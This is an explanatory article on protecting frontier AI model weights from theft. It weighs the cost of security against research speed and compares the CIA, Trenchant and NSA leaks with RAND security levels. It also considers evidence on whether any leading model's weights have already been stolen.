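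Whether insights or weights are the greater loss depends on the thief. A criminal gang can start looking for software flaws with stolen weights, but could do little with a better training method. A rival developer might prefer the method. One that halves the cost of a $200 million training run saves $100 million, and may also halve the cost of training later models. The method loses value once other researchers discover it or someone publishes it, which could happen within months.

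### Should security come before capability?

People who want companies to put security first point out that stolen weights can't be recalled and that the strongest protections take years to build. Models improve much faster. If a company starts building those protections only when a model is dangerous, they will arrive too late for that model and probably for its successors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies spend too little on security for the risks they describe. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

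Slower research is a serious objection to strict security. Researchers on an isolated network have to wait for approvals and may be unable to use ordinary online tools. Mehta notes that the measures Rosen wants could slow both the development and the improvement of models. For a company in a close race, these delays may be a bigger problem than the expense of guards and equipment.

If strong security slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose about 37 days of progress in a year. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones. If a theft would wipe out a lead of that size, the security would make up for the slowdown only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by about 39 percentage points, and few companies would put their risk that high.

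That calculation counts only the company's lead and leaves out the hospitals and other organisations that a thief might attack with the stolen model. They would suffer much of the harm but have no say in how the company protects its weights. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to spend too little on security. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view, because a rule that applied to every American company would slow them all without putting any of them behind the others.

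Strong security could slow American research without slowing a Chinese competitor, and those who put speed first can reasonably worry about that. But if the competitor is stealing the results, faster American research helps it too. Much of the disagreement is about how likely theft is and how much strong security would slow research, and neither side has good public figures for either.

### What the NSA and CIA leaks prove

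Sceptics also argue that AI companies may have little hope of keeping their weights secret, because tools leaked even from the NSA and the CIA, which had far stronger security cultures than any AI company. The CIA example supports this argument much less than it first appears to, because the agency's investigators identified the protections it lacked.

| Organisation | A protection it had | Protections it lacked or apparently lacked |
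| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA (Vault 7) | Stricter rules, but only on its ordinary office network | User monitoring, a robust record of activity, an effective block on copying to removable drives |
| Trenchant | A network with no internet connection | A second person to approve copies, log reviews by someone the general manager could not overrule |
| NSA (Shadow Brokers) | Secrecy rules and staff vetting | Unknown, because nobody has proved how the tools got out |

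RAND asks companies at SL2 to log every sensitive action. The CIA's development network had no robust record of activity, so it fell short of even SL2 on this point. Its leak is hardly evidence that a company at SL5 would fail to protect its weights.

In the Vault 7 case, WikiLeaks apparently did not get the CIA's finished tools, which were in a better-protected folder. The folder's size may have helped as much as its access rules, and both would help protect model weights.

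The NSA's losses are harder to dismiss. Some of its exploits may have escaped because the agency had to send them to other people's computers to use them, whereas AI companies can keep the weights in-house and send out only answers. But two people who had passed the NSA's vetting also took files home, Nghia Hoang Pho for about five years and Harold Martin for about twenty. Either the agency had no effective control on what people carried out of the building, or it had one that failed for many years. The public evidence doesn't settle which.

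A better argument for the sceptics is that the CIA's protections were missing because the agency had let its hackers put speed first, which broke none of its own rules. AI companies are under similar pressure to move fast, and they have written many of their own standards. A company could announce that it had reached SL5 and still have a shared password or an unmonitored server. Outside inspectors would need real access to find such gaps, and Anthropic says RAND did not have it.

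### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because people posted the files publicly, but a spy would use a stolen model in secret.

The lack of reported thefts should therefore change a reader's estimate of whether one has happened very little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has stolen a leading model, and that nine out of ten such thefts would still be secret. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate only to about 18%. Even if half of all thefts came to light, it would fall only to 11%. The earlier cases make a high rate of secrecy plausible, since even the CIA took about a year to learn of its loss.

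The behaviour of Chinese AI companies is slightly better evidence. They have sent the best American models millions of questions through fraudulent accounts, which they would have less reason to do if they had the weights. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also far worse than the leading American models at writing exploits, which suggests that Moonshot, at least, did not have a stolen copy. A state intelligence agency could still have one without sharing it.
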